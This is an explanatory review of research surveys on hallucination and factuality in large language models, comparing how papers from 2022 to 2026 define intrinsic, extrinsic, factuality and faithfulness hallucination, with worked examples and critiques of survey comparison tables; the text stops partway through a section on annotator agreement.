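# Surveys of hallucination and factuality in large language models

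## The surveys and the terms they use

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on trillions of words and word fragments, mostly from the web, and it can then answer questions, summarise documents and hold a conversation. Some of its output is fluent but false or unsupported, which researchers call *hallucination*. This definition doesn't specify what to check the output against, which could be an article the user pasted in, the user's instructions, or facts about the world. Since 2022, several teams have written review papers, called surveys, that differ on this point. Later researchers have borrowed heavily from their vocabulary.

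### How a fluent false statement comes about

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a question $x$ and the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}$ that are already there, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

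$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The training objective has no term for truth. A sentence gets a high probability if the training text has made its wording likely, whether or not the sentence is true.

*Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks who was the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal. The model answers Queen Urraca of Castile, but the correct answer is Dulce Berenguer of Barcelona. The model's answer is grammatical and names a queen from the right century and peninsula, so nothing in the wording would warn a user who doesn't know the family tree. Urraca was Afonso's wife, and texts about him mention her often, which may be why the model named her.

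Four terms recur in the surveys, and the example of Afonso's mother can illustrate them. *Parametric knowledge* is the information that a model has stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. When a user asks about Afonso and supplies nothing else, the model can draw only on this information, which has gaps and goes out of date.

*Retrieval-augmented generation* gives the model a second source of information. A search program fetches documents, such as an encyclopedia entry on Afonso, and the model receives them together with the question. This does not guarantee a correct answer. *Factuality of Large Language Models* (Yuxia Wang, Minghan Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the fetched text may contradict what the model has stored, and that the database may itself be inaccurate or out of date. Retrieval also makes a new kind of error possible, because the answer can misreport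 the fetched text.

An *atomic claim* is a short statement containing one fact. "Afonso II, the third king of Portugal, was the son of Urraca of Castile" contains two atomic claims, a true one about his place in the line of kings and a false one about his mother. Automatic fact-checkers split a long answer into such claims, look up evidence for each on Wikipedia or the open web, and report the share that is true. This sentence would score 50 per cent, even if the user had asked only who Afonso's mother was and so received a wrong answer.

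*Abstention* is declining to answer. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would make no false claims about Afonso, but it would be useless. Zhang and colleagues classify needless refusal as under-informativeness, a fault separate from hallucination. Training can make a model more or less likely to abstain. Yuxia Wang and colleagues describe how fine-tuning a model on questions outside its stored knowledge risks teaching it to answer such questions anyway. They also describe a method called R-tuning, which does the reverse by finding the questions that the model's stored knowledge does not cover and training the model to decline them.

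### Where the word came from

In computer vision, the word "hallucination" once described something engineers wanted programs to do, which was to add plausible detail to an image. Eric Mjolsness used it in a doctoral thesis in 1986, and Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade used it in 1999 for a method that turns a coarse picture of a face into a sharp one. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the word to Baker and Kanade. It adds image synthesis and the filling-in of missing picture regions as other positive uses, and describes this kind of hallucination as "something we take advantage of rather than avoid".

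Researchers in the same field who worked on image captioning and object detection then began to use the word for errors, saying that a program hallucinated when it reported an object that was not in the picture. In 2015 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy used it for a web link that his small language model had made up, and in 2017 Google researchers used it for machine translations unrelated to the source sentence. In both the approving and the disapproving sense, a program fills a gap with something plausible, which helps a viewer who wants a sharper image of a face but not a reader who wants to know what a document says.

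Ji and colleagues defend borrowing the term "hallucination" from psychology, where it means a perception that feels real but has no outside stimulus. They argue that hallucinated text likewise seems to rest on a real context and is hard to recognise at first glance. Their argument is about how the text strikes a reader and does not require that a model perceive anything, but critics of the word mostly object that it suggests that models do perceive. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (2025), a review of 64 studies in which people judged model output, found no consistent definition of the term among them.

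### Nine surveys

Ji and colleagues wrote their survey before ChatGPT was released. Earlier reviews had each covered a single task, such as summarisation or translation, and Ji and colleagues set out to cover all the main ones together. In most of these tasks the program works from a source, such as an article to summarise or a table to put into words, so they sorted errors by their relation to the source. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source, while extrinsic ones are neither supported nor contradicted by it.

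After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people began to ask language models questions without supplying a source. In the autumn of 2023, three teams posted surveys within ten weeks of one another, and each defined the problem differently. Zhang and colleagues distinguished conflicts with the user's input, with the model's own earlier text, and with facts about the world. In *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models*, Cunxiang Wang and colleagues surveyed factuality, meaning agreement with established facts. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) kept the word hallucination and divided it into factuality and faithfulness hallucinations. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's input or from the output's own logic.

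The surveys of 2024 were narrower. Tonmoy, Zaman and colleagues covered only remedies, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Hallucination Mitigation Techniques in Large Language Models*. Yuxia Wang and colleagues tried to distinguish the concepts of hallucination and factuality. Siheng Li and colleagues wrote on honesty, which concerns whether a model's statements match what it internally represents, whether or not the statements are true. Two recent surveys are broad again. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, follow a model's development from data collection to use, and Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, organize the literature by what they call the hallucination lifecycle.

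| Survey | First posting, then journal version where known | Scope | Main division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | February 2022; *ACM Computing Surveys*, March 2023 | Text-generation tasks, with a short part on images | Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination |
| Zhang and colleagues | September 2023; *Computational Linguistics*, December 2025 | Large language models, mainly factual errors | Conflict with input, with context, with facts |
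| Cunxiang Wang and colleagues | October 2023 | Factuality: evaluation and improvement | Methods with and without retrieval |
| Huang and colleagues | November 2023; *ACM Transactions on Information Systems*, January 2025 | Causes, detection, benchmarks, mitigation | Factuality and faithfulness hallucination |
| Tonmoy and colleagues | January 2024 | Mitigation only | Prompting, retrieval, self-refinement, decoding |
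| Yuxia Wang and colleagues | February 2024 | Factuality, in text and images | Factuality set apart from hallucination; tests grouped by form of answer |
| Siheng Li and colleagues | September 2024 | Honesty | Self-knowledge and self-expression |
| Alansari and Luqman | October 2025 | Causes, detection, mitigation, including languages with little data | Causes by six stages of development |
| Lamba and colleagues | August 2026 | Causes, detection, mitigation, prevention | Those four stages, each across data, training and inference |

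Zhang and colleagues first posted their survey in 2023 and kept revising it before it appeared in a journal more than two years later. The journal version includes an error made by Llama 3.1, which Meta released ten months after the survey first went online. A sentence cited as work from 2023 may well date from 2025.

Citation counts are even less reliable. The website Awesome LLM Papers, which names no citation index as its source, listed 1,780 citations for Ji and colleagues in October 2025 and 55 for Zhang and colleagues that December. The 55 is hard to believe, since most later surveys cite Zhang and colleagues. The site probably counted only one version of the paper. The 1,780 fits the impression that everybody cites Ji and colleagues, but without a named index it is only a rough figure and cannot be used to rank the surveys.

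Even an exact citation count would show only how many papers list a survey among their references. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations, cites five of the nine surveys in the table, and each gains one citation whether or not the paper uses its categories. A paper can also cite a survey it departs from. Zhang and colleagues, for example, cite Ji and colleagues for the older definition of hallucination, then argue that the meaning has expanded and replace that definition with a new division.

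A survey can also influence later work without being credited. One sentence in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, another survey, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), attributes the division into input, context and fact conflicts to a paper by Banerjee and colleagues. The division comes from Zhang and colleagues, whom Yuxia Wang and colleagues had already credited in 2024. Whether people build tests and detectors around a survey's categories is better evidence of its influence than either kind of count.

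### How each survey makes room for itself

There are now so many surveys that anyone writing a new one has to explain why it is needed. Ji and colleagues could justify theirs in a sentence, because nobody had covered all the tasks together. Later teams often use a table showing which topics the earlier surveys and their own cover.

| Table in | Earlier surveys compared | Criteria | Own score | Best score of any other |
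|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuxia Wang and colleagues | 7 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Li and colleagues, *Loki's Dance* | 7 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Alansari and Luqman | 11 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Lamba and colleagues | 10 | 13 | 13 | 6 |

All four surveys get full marks in their own comparison tables, which is unsurprising because the people who chose the criteria also filled in the ticks. The table by Yuxia Wang and colleagues is the most informative. It has ticks for evaluation, improvement and coverage of images, and it also gives each survey's date and length and a written comment. They criticize Tonmoy and colleagues for not comparing the remedies they list, and Cunxiang Wang and colleagues for overlooking the main bottlenecks. They describe the surveys by Huang and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues without criticism. They also say that earlier surveys in general lack in-depth discussion or are too specific,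 which is a little odd given the page counts they list, 9 for their own survey and 49 for Huang and colleagues'.

Lamba and colleagues give ten earlier surveys a tick or a cross on each of 13 criteria from their own framework. Twelve of the criteria combine four stages (cause, detection, mitigation, prevention) with three phases (data, training, inference), and the last covers benchmarks. A survey organized any other way was bound to score badly. Some of the crosses are also hard to defend. None of the ten surveys gets a tick for detection, although Ji and colleagues have a chapter on metrics that measure hallucination in finished text, and Zhang and colleagues name detection first among the efforts they review. Lamba and colleagues count work as detection if it detects a hallucination after it occurs, and the metrics in Ji and colleagues' chapter seem to qualify. Lamba and colleagues also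 give a survey by Rawte and colleagues zero out of 13, including crosses for causes, yet cite it to support their opening statement on what causes hallucination.

The claim to completeness also rests on only 30 articles, which Lamba and colleagues selected from an initial 157. They dropped 58 because they could not get the full text, which is strange because most papers in the field are free online. They say they wanted a focused selection rather than a catalogue, which is reasonable, but 13 out of 13 then means little more than that each category has something in it.

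Where the tables overlap, they often disagree. Li and colleagues give Zhang and colleagues a tick for detection, but Lamba and colleagues give them a cross. For benchmarks, Alansari and Luqman give the same survey a tick and Li and colleagues give it a cross, though Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that they present a taxonomy of evaluation benchmarks. Yuxia Wang and colleagues credit Huang and colleagues with covering evaluation, but Li and colleagues do not. According to Yuxia Wang and colleagues, Tonmoy and colleagues do not discuss open questions and challenges, but Alansari and Luqman give them a tick for stating limitations and future directions. Some of these disagreements come from differing definitions, since a column headed "evaluation" can mean several things. Still, a reader who relied on any one table to choose an older survey would sometimes choose wrongly.

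The tables are more useful as a record of what each team thought was new at the time. In Yuxia Wang's 2024 table, images stand out. In 2025, Li and colleagues added mathematical accounts of hallucination, and Alansari and Luqman added languages other than English and reasoning-based remedies. In 2026, Lamba and colleagues separated prevention from mitigation. These columns all show whether a survey covers a topic. None of the four tables has a column for whether two readers using a survey's definitions would put the same model output in the same category.

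## Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

The oldest division in the surveys comes from research on news summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied how often summarising programs make things up and where the made-up material comes from. They called a hallucination *intrinsic* if the program assembled it from material in the article, and *extrinsic* if the material came from somewhere else. Ji and colleagues kept the two terms but changed the test, and later researchers have changed it again, so the same sentence can be intrinsic in one paper and extrinsic in another.

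### Counting hallucinations in news summaries

Maynez's team at Google Research used XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence introduction written by a journalist. A program has to produce that sentence from the rest of the article. The team drew 500 articles at random and took five summaries of each, four by different programs and one by the journalist. Three trained annotators compared each summary with its article, marked every stretch that the article did not support, and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked the same word.

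Depending on the program, 73 to 79 per cent of summaries contained a hallucination. Extrinsic hallucinations appeared in 63 to 72 per cent of summaries, and intrinsic ones in 17 to 20 per cent. The rate for the journalists' introductions was 77 per cent, because an introduction often contains facts that the article doesn't repeat. Programs trained on these pairs of articles and introductions were therefore learning, in part, to add information that wasn't in the article.

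In a second round, the annotators used Wikipedia and Google to check whether the hallucinated summaries were true. The best program, built on Google's language model BERT, put extrinsic material into 64.1 per cent of its summaries. The annotators unanimously judged about a tenth of these true, or 6.6 per cent of all the program's summaries. For an older program that could copy words from the article, they unanimously judged about one in thirty of the summaries with extrinsic material true.

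Maynez and colleagues use an article about Zac Goldsmith, who was standing for mayor of London, as an illustration. One program called him "Nigel Goldsmith", and they class "Nigel" as extrinsic because the name appears nowhere in the article. Another called him a "former London mayoral candidate", which they class as intrinsic because the program combined words from the article into a claim the article does not confirm.

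### The vaccine example

Ji and colleagues credit earlier work for the two categories but define them differently. They call a hallucination intrinsic if the source contradicts the output, and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. Both Goldsmith examples therefore switch categories. "Nigel" becomes intrinsic because it contradicts the article, and "former candidate" becomes extrinsic because it is merely unconfirmed.

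The main example is a short passage about vaccines. According to the passage, the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready this year, although clinical trials have begun. One summary reads "The first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2021", which is intrinsic because it contradicts the passage. Another reads "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine", which is extrinsic because the passage mentions trials but gives no country, so a reader can neither confirm nor reject the claim.

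The passage and the sentence about China come from *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021), which labels the sentence an "Out of Article Error". *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of fact-checking, reprints the passage with both summaries.

The Ebola sentence would be extrinsic by the original test, because the year 2021 isn't in the passage. Some researchers kept that test. For *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) paid crowd workers to insert one error at a time into news summaries. A worker asked for an extrinsic error wrote that floods had "pummeled" St Louis, and the team relabelled it intrinsic because the article contained that word. Overall, 16 per cent of the workers' errors were not of the type requested, so the original test was not easy to apply either.

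Ji and colleagues extended their version to other tasks, with a different source for each.

| Task | Source | Intrinsic example | Extrinsic example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | A database record of a moderately priced hotel | The hotel is expensive | The hotel is in San Diego |
| Question answering | Wikipedia pages | The Dow Jones index covers 30 stock indexes (it covers 30 companies) | A Sadducee is a deceitful person |
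| Data-to-text | A basketball table with 18 wins and 5 losses | The team's record is 18–4 | The team has won six of its last seven games |
| Translation | A Chinese sentence saying that Michael went to the bookstore | Jerry didn't go to the bookstore | Michael went happily, with a friend |

The intrinsic example in every row is an error, but how much an extrinsic addition matters depends on the task. Ji and colleagues expect little tolerance for additions in summaries and descriptions of data, and more in conversation, where replies should also be engaging. In translation, adding that Michael was with a friend is an error even if it is true. The two categories fit the existing literature least well in translation, where most researchers used "hallucination" for a translation with no connection to its source. Ji and colleagues applied the categories there partly to keep the tasks consistent.

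### Additions that are true

An extrinsic statement can be true, because it is checked only against the source. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives the example of a BBC article that refers to "Mr Juncker". A program summarising it wrote "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". Neither the first name nor the office is in the article, but both are correct, and they help a reader who doesn't follow European politics.

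To find out how common this was, they had BART, a leading language model of the time, summarise 800 XSum articles. They extracted 2,838 names, places, dates, numbers and similar items from the summaries, and five people checked each one against the article and, if the article didn't support it, against the web. The article supported 1,921 of them. Another 55 misused something from the article, and the team set these aside as intrinsic. The rest were additions, of which 441 (51 per cent) were true and 421 were either false or impossible to confirm online.

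That is far from the one in ten that Maynez and colleagues found for their best program, probably largely because the two teams counted different things. Maynez's annotators judged whole summaries, so one false detail made a summary false. In the Goldsmith example, one program correctly added that the election was in 2016 but also invented a "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin". That summary counts as false, but an item-by-item count would credit the year. The models also differed, and developers have long since replaced all of them, so neither percentage is a guide to current systems.

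Cao and colleagues also built a program to separate true additions from false ones. For an item $e$ in a summary, let $c$ be the rest of the summary and $S$ the article. The program computes two probabilities:

$$p_{\text{prior}}(e) = P(e \mid c), \qquad p_{\text{post}}(e) = P(e \mid c, S)$$

For the prior, a language model guesses the missing item from the rest of the summary alone. For the posterior, a second model, trained on pairs of articles and summaries, also uses the article. The idea is that the article should make a true addition more likely even if the addition doesn't appear in it. For example, an article about a Mr Juncker at the European Parliament is good evidence for the first name "Jean-Claude", but not for a name that the program has invented. False items did tend to have low prior and posterior probabilities, while true additions tended to have a high posterior.

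A classifier then compares each new item with the 20 most similar items that people have labelled, using the two probabilities and whether the item occurs in the article. It correctly judged the truth of 91 per cent of test items, compared with 81 per cent for a rule that treats everything missing from the article as false. It did worse at sorting items into supported, true addition and false addition, finding only 56 per cent of the false additions.

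The simple rule was almost as good as the classifier at deciding whether an item was an addition (92.9 against 93.1 per cent). For names and dates, then, finding extrinsic material mostly meant searching the article, and the hard part was deciding whether that material was true.

Ji and colleagues also count it as hallucination when a model outputs someone's real phone number or e-mail address from its training data, because that information is not in the source. Such output creates a privacy problem because it is accurate.

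### Questions without a source

All these experiments included an article to check against, but someone who asks a chatbot who the mother of Afonso II was usually supplies no document. Taken literally, the definition by Ji and colleagues then makes every answer an extrinsic hallucination, because there is no source to support or contradict it. This would include both the correct answer, Dulce of Barcelona, and an incorrect one, Urraca of Castile.

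Ji's team avoid this result by changing what counts as the source. They note that question answering did not yet have a standard definition of hallucination, and that researchers in that field mainly studied intrinsic hallucination, with world knowledge as the source. Ordinary factual errors like the claim about Urraca then become intrinsic, because world knowledge contradicts them, and only claims that nobody can check remain extrinsic.

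Their own examples use a narrower source, checking answers against particular Wikipedia pages. They call the answer about Sadducees extrinsic because it can't be verified from those pages. But any encyclopedia would show that the Sadducees were an ancient Jewish group, so the same answer would be intrinsic if the source were world knowledge. The category therefore depends on which sources the person checking is allowed to use.

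*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem. A model is given a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and is asked where he lives. It answers that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarisation might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on question answering might not, because it is true.

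They propose that anyone testing a model should first state what the reference is and which information takes priority in a conflict. Each claim can then be judged true, false or unknown, and an answer counts as a hallucination if it contains a false claim. This settles the Holmes case once the tester has made those choices. However, it excludes most extrinsic hallucinations as Ji's team define them, because claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts are unknown, not false. The sentence about Chinese trials would count as a hallucination only if the tester also ruled that anything missing from the passage is false.

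### Three meanings of "extrinsic"

Some later researchers did not keep Ji's definition. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang and colleagues restate it before proposing their own division. They define extrinsic output in their introduction as output that the source cannot verify, but a few pages later as output that neither the source nor "external knowledge bases" can verify.

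*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) redefines extrinsic hallucination more drastically, to keep hallucination separate from factual error. Yejin Bang, Ziwei Ji and Pascale Fung worked on both this paper and the 2022 survey. *HalluLens* defines an extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's *training data* and that the input neither supports nor refutes. The sentence about Chinese trials is classified differently under each definition.

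| Definition | What the checker consults | "China has already started clinical trials…" |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | The passage | Extrinsic |
| Huang and colleagues, restating Ji | The passage and outside references | Extrinsic only if outside references leave it open |
| Bang and colleagues | The training data and the passage | Extrinsic if the training data doesn't bear it out, and intrinsic either way |

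Under the restatement by Huang and colleagues, checking a news archive could change how the sentence is classified. If the archive confirmed the trials, the sentence would no longer be a hallucination of either kind. If it showed that there had been no such trials, the sentence would be false but fit neither category. It would not be extrinsic, because someone had checked it, or intrinsic, because they reserve that word for conflicts with the source. This causes few problems in their own survey, where such an error counts as a factuality hallucination, but anyone who uses only the two restated definitions will have no category for it.

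When training data is the standard, whether a statement is an extrinsic hallucination depends on the model. A model whose training data includes reports of Chinese trials could write the sentence without an extrinsic hallucination, but one whose data ends in 2018 could not. A false statement that the training data supports is not an extrinsic hallucination either. The phone number also changes category, because a model that recites it correctly is consistent with its training data. Outsiders can seldom search a company's training data, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it.

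The definition of intrinsic hallucination in HalluLens causes a further problem because it overlaps with the definition of extrinsic hallucination. It covers output that contradicts the input, as before, but also output that the input does not support. The passage doesn't support the sentence about China, so the sentence is intrinsic whatever the training data contains. If the training data has nothing on Chinese trials, the sentence is also extrinsic. The examples in HalluLens don't show this overlap. In one, a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and the model answers Paris, which contradicts the document. In another, the model describes a bookstore that doesn't exist, and there is no document. The overlap appears only when a model has a document and adds something to it, which is the situation the term "extrinsic" was coined to describe.

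Other papers have mixed the meanings further. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) and *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) both include training data in the definition of extrinsic hallucination. *Text Generation* (2024), a review of the wider field, instead includes it in the definition of *intrinsic* hallucinations, which it describes as unfaithful to "the training data or input text". Alansari and Luqman refer only to the source in their definitions and add that extrinsic content is often accurate. Readers therefore have to check how each recent paper defines the terms.

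### Tasks with a supplied document

When there is a document, Ji's version of the distinction is still useful, because contradictions and additions need different checks. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that software can sometimes find a contradiction by testing whether the summary follows from the document, but an addition often needs outside fact-checking. Maynez and colleagues had already tried the first kind of check with a program. Its scores correlated at 0.43 with annotators' judgements of whether a summary was faithful to the article, but at only 0.26 with their judgements of whether it was true.

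It is less clear which kind is easier to detect. *Theoretical Foundations* says intrinsic hallucinations are often easier, and gives the example of a summary that moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. But Ma and colleagues found that automatic metrics had particular trouble with intrinsic errors. I suspect much of this disagreement is about definitions.

Ma's team would class the "Rome" error as extrinsic because the word doesn't appear in the article. Their intrinsic errors reuse the article's words. In one example, a worker took the number from "250 kilograms" of cocaine and wrote that the drugs were worth $250 million instead of $105 million. A metric that checks whether a summary's words and numbers appear in the article can easily miss this kind of error.

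The distinction also lets users set separate rules for each kind of hallucination. A hospital summarising patient records with a program would want no contradictions, and probably no additions either, however plausible. A news site might accept true additions, as Maynez and colleagues do if the additions improve the summary.

Retrieval-augmented generation has again made it common to give models source documents. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) tests for intrinsic hallucination with RAGTruth, a collection of retrieval-based answers in which people have marked the hallucinated words. It tests for extrinsic hallucination with the tasks from HalluLens, which use the training-data definition. It warns that differences in results across such benchmarks partly reflect differences in how they define hallucination.

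## Factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination

In 2023 two surveys argued that the division into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, which depends on having a source, no longer suited general-purpose assistants. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the new models each performed many kinds of task. Huang and colleagues argued more specifically that assistants mostly deal with open questions, so their hallucinations are mostly factual errors. They added that assistants are also supposed to follow users' instructions, which was hardly an issue for a program that could only summarise.

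Huang and colleagues' two main terms, factuality and faithfulness, were already in use. Ji and colleagues had defined faithfulness as consistency with the source and called it the antonym of hallucination. Huang and colleagues also counted factual errors as hallucinations, which later critics object to, and broadened faithfulness to include following instructions and being logically consistent.

### Three kinds of conflict

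Zhang and colleagues sort hallucinations by what the output conflicts with. An *input-conflicting* hallucination departs from what the user supplied. In their example, a user asks for a summary of a text about playing basketball with "my friend Hill", and the model writes "Lucas and I love playing basketball". Misunderstanding the user's instruction also counts, because the instruction is part of the input.

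A *context-conflicting* hallucination contradicts something the model wrote earlier. For example, a model asked about the NBA commissioner starts by describing Adam Silver and ends by criticising his predecessor, Stern. A *fact-conflicting* hallucination contradicts world knowledge, as when the model names the wrong mother for Afonso II.

Two of these categories are wider than their names suggest. Zhang's team gave Llama 3.1 several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in Japan his mentor had returned to. They call its answer, Eihei-ji, a clear case of input-conflicting hallucination, although the paragraphs never mentioned the temple and so did not contradict the answer. Fact-conflicting hallucination also includes any statement that nobody can verify. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers would exempt sensible but unverifiable statements, such as an idea for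 a research paper, and that such output can be harmless. They include these statements anyway to keep the rule simple.

### Two types and five subtypes

Huang's first type, *factuality hallucination*, has two subtypes. One is *factual contradiction*, where the output conflicts with known facts. For example, when asked about Thomas Edison's contributions, a model generates the claims that he developed the first practical telephone and invented the light bulb. The telephone claim is an "entity error" because it names Edison instead of Alexander Graham Bell. The light bulb claim is a "relation error" because Edison improved the light bulb rather than inventing it.

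A *factual fabrication* is output that nobody can check against established knowledge. One example is the claim that building the Eiffel Tower led to the extinction of the "Parisian tiger", an animal for which there is no evidence. Another is the claim that the tower's construction is widely recognised as the start of the global green architecture movement. Huang and colleagues call the second an "overclaim", meaning a claim that lacks general acceptance.

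*Faithfulness hallucination* has three subtypes:

- *Instruction inconsistency*: a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital of France is Paris.
- *Context inconsistency*: a retrieved passage says that the Nile originates in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the model's summary says "the mountain ranges of central Africa".
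- *Logical inconsistency*: a model solving $2x + 3 = 11$ correctly subtracts 3 to get $2x = 8$, then divides by 2 and gets $x = 3$.

The survey's table of examples lists $x = 3$ as the wrong answer to the equation, but the text discussing the table mistakenly lists $x = 4$, which is the correct answer.

The two surveys also define "context" differently. Zhang's team uses it for the model's own earlier output, while Huang's team uses it for the document or other information that the user supplied. The Nile summary is therefore a context error only under Huang's definition, and the switch from Silver to Stern is a context error only under Zhang's. A reported rate of "context hallucinations" is ambiguous unless the paper specifies which definition it uses.

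Yuxia Wang and colleagues describe Huang's faithfulness hallucination as a merger of Zhang's input and context conflicts, with logical inconsistency added. But Zhang's example of a context conflict, the switch from Silver to Stern, has no obvious place in Huang's scheme except under logical inconsistency. Much of this apparent addition is therefore Zhang's context conflict under another name, extended to steps in reasoning.

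### The same outputs under three schemes

The table below classifies five outputs under each scheme. The first three come from Huang's team, the fourth from Zhang's team and the fifth from Ji's team. Where a survey doesn't discuss an example, the label follows from that survey's definitions.

| Output | Ji and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Nile rises in "mountain ranges", where the passage has the Great Lakes region | Intrinsic | Input-conflicting | Context inconsistency |
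| $2x = 8$, so $x = 3$ | Intrinsic, if the equation is the source | Context-conflicting | Logical inconsistency |
| "The capital of France is Paris", in place of a translation | Extrinsic, if it counts at all | Input-conflicting | Instruction inconsistency |
| Urraca of Castile was the mother of Afonso II | Intrinsic, if world knowledge is the source | Fact-conflicting | Factual contradiction |
| China has started vaccine trials, where the passage names no country | Extrinsic | Input-conflicting | Context inconsistency, probably |

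The newer schemes work better for questions that come without a document, because people can use them to classify the answer about Afonso without first deciding what counts as the source.

When there is a source document, Zhang's scheme, and probably Huang's, doesn't separate claims that contradict it from claims that add to it. The Nile summary, which is supposed to contradict its passage, gets the same label as the vaccine sentence, which adds to one. Huang's team define context inconsistency as being unfaithful to the information the user provided, which doesn't settle whether additions count. But they apply the term when a model assumes that a nurse is a woman although the user's text gives no gender, and that is an addition. Their scheme distinguishes contradicted from unsupported claims only for facts about the world, as factual contradiction and factual fabrication.

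One advantage of the merger is that the label doesn't depend on whether a summary contradicts its source or only adds to it. In the Nile example, the Great Lakes region contains mountains, and some of the river's headstreams rise in the highlands of Rwanda and Burundi. A strict reader could say that the summary adds a detail without contradicting the passage, and so call it extrinsic in Ji's scheme, but the labels from Zhang and Huang would stay the same.

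### Overlaps and gaps

A sentence can be both a factuality hallucination and a faithfulness hallucination, because the two categories compare the output with different things. The summary that moves the approval of the Ebola vaccine to 2021, for instance, is unfaithful to its passage and also false. An accurate summary of a mistaken article is faithful but repeats a falsehood. Huang's definitions give no rule for which label takes priority when both apply.

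*Loki's Dance of Illusions*, the survey by Li and colleagues, gives an example that fits three types of hallucination at once. A user asks for Joe Biden's achievements as president. The model says that he took office in 2020, promises to describe his record in office, and then describes tariffs that he supposedly introduced during Trump's term. The year is wrong, the tariffs contradict what the model said it would describe, and the response doesn't list the achievements the user asked for. Li and colleagues conclude that the boundaries between the types are not always distinct.

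Logical inconsistency overlaps with factual error, since if two statements about the world can't both be true, at least one is false. The category is still useful because a checker can detect the contradiction without knowing which statement is false or having a reference source.

The boundaries between the smaller subdivisions are also unclear. Most people would call the claim about the Parisian tiger simply false, which would make it a contradiction. The answer that Urraca was Afonso's mother looks like an entity error because it gives the wrong name, but Urraca was his wife, so one could equally say that the model linked the right two people by the wrong relation.

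Some outputs also count as hallucinations in one survey but not in another. Zhang and colleagues treat incompleteness as a separate problem, as when a model announces four steps for changing a tyre and gives only two. Li and colleagues class a true but incomplete answer as a faithfulness hallucination. If a user asks when Biden took office and whom he defeated, a reply with only the correct date qualifies, though to a lesser degree than one that answers neither question. If a model describes a typical schoolteacher as a woman, Zhang and colleagues class this as bias, which they separate from hallucination. Huang and colleagues would count a similar assumption about a nurse as a hallucination if the model made it while working from a user's text.

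### Whether slips and missed instructions belong

Few people would call it hallucination when a pupil divides 8 by 2 and gets 3, or when a waiter brings the wrong dish. The best argument for applying the word to similar errors by a language model is that people who rely on an assistant expect its output to agree with the facts, the supplied document, the request and its own earlier steps. A fluent departure from any of these can mislead them.

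Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, chose Huang's scheme for a similar reason, as they wanted categories based on what an output should be consistent with. They study medical reasoning, where a doctor may act on the model's explanation as well as its conclusion. One of their examples of logical inconsistency is an explanation that calls a patient's renal function normal and then advises adjusting for renal impairment. A doctor who reads only one of those statements could give the wrong dose.

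Failures to follow instructions can also be hard to distinguish from errors about a document. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a model was told to summarise an article at a given location but summarised a different text. The model didn't follow the instruction, and its summary wasn't supported by the article the user had specified.

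This case is stronger for the equation than for "Paris". In their abstract, Huang and colleagues describe hallucination as "generating plausible yet nonfactual content". The answer $x = 3$ is plausible and false, but their own example "The capital of France is Paris" doesn't fit the description, because it is true and a user who wanted Spanish can see immediately that something has gone wrong. They also exclude cases where a model departs from an instruction because of safety guidelines, although a user whose harmless translation request is refused doesn't get a translation either. Instruction inconsistency is a fault, but "failure to follow instructions" describes it better than "hallucination".

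Whether a false claim counts as a hallucination may also depend on how confident the model sounds. Annotators for *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a shared task on detecting hallucinations, had instructions to label fabricated claims as hallucinations if the model presented them as fact. A wrong answer given with hesitation or an admission of ignorance counted as an ordinary error. Zhang's and Huang's categories do not depend on the model's expressed confidence.

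### How well annotators agree

Overlapping categories would matter less if people applied them in the same way. The usual measure of this is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

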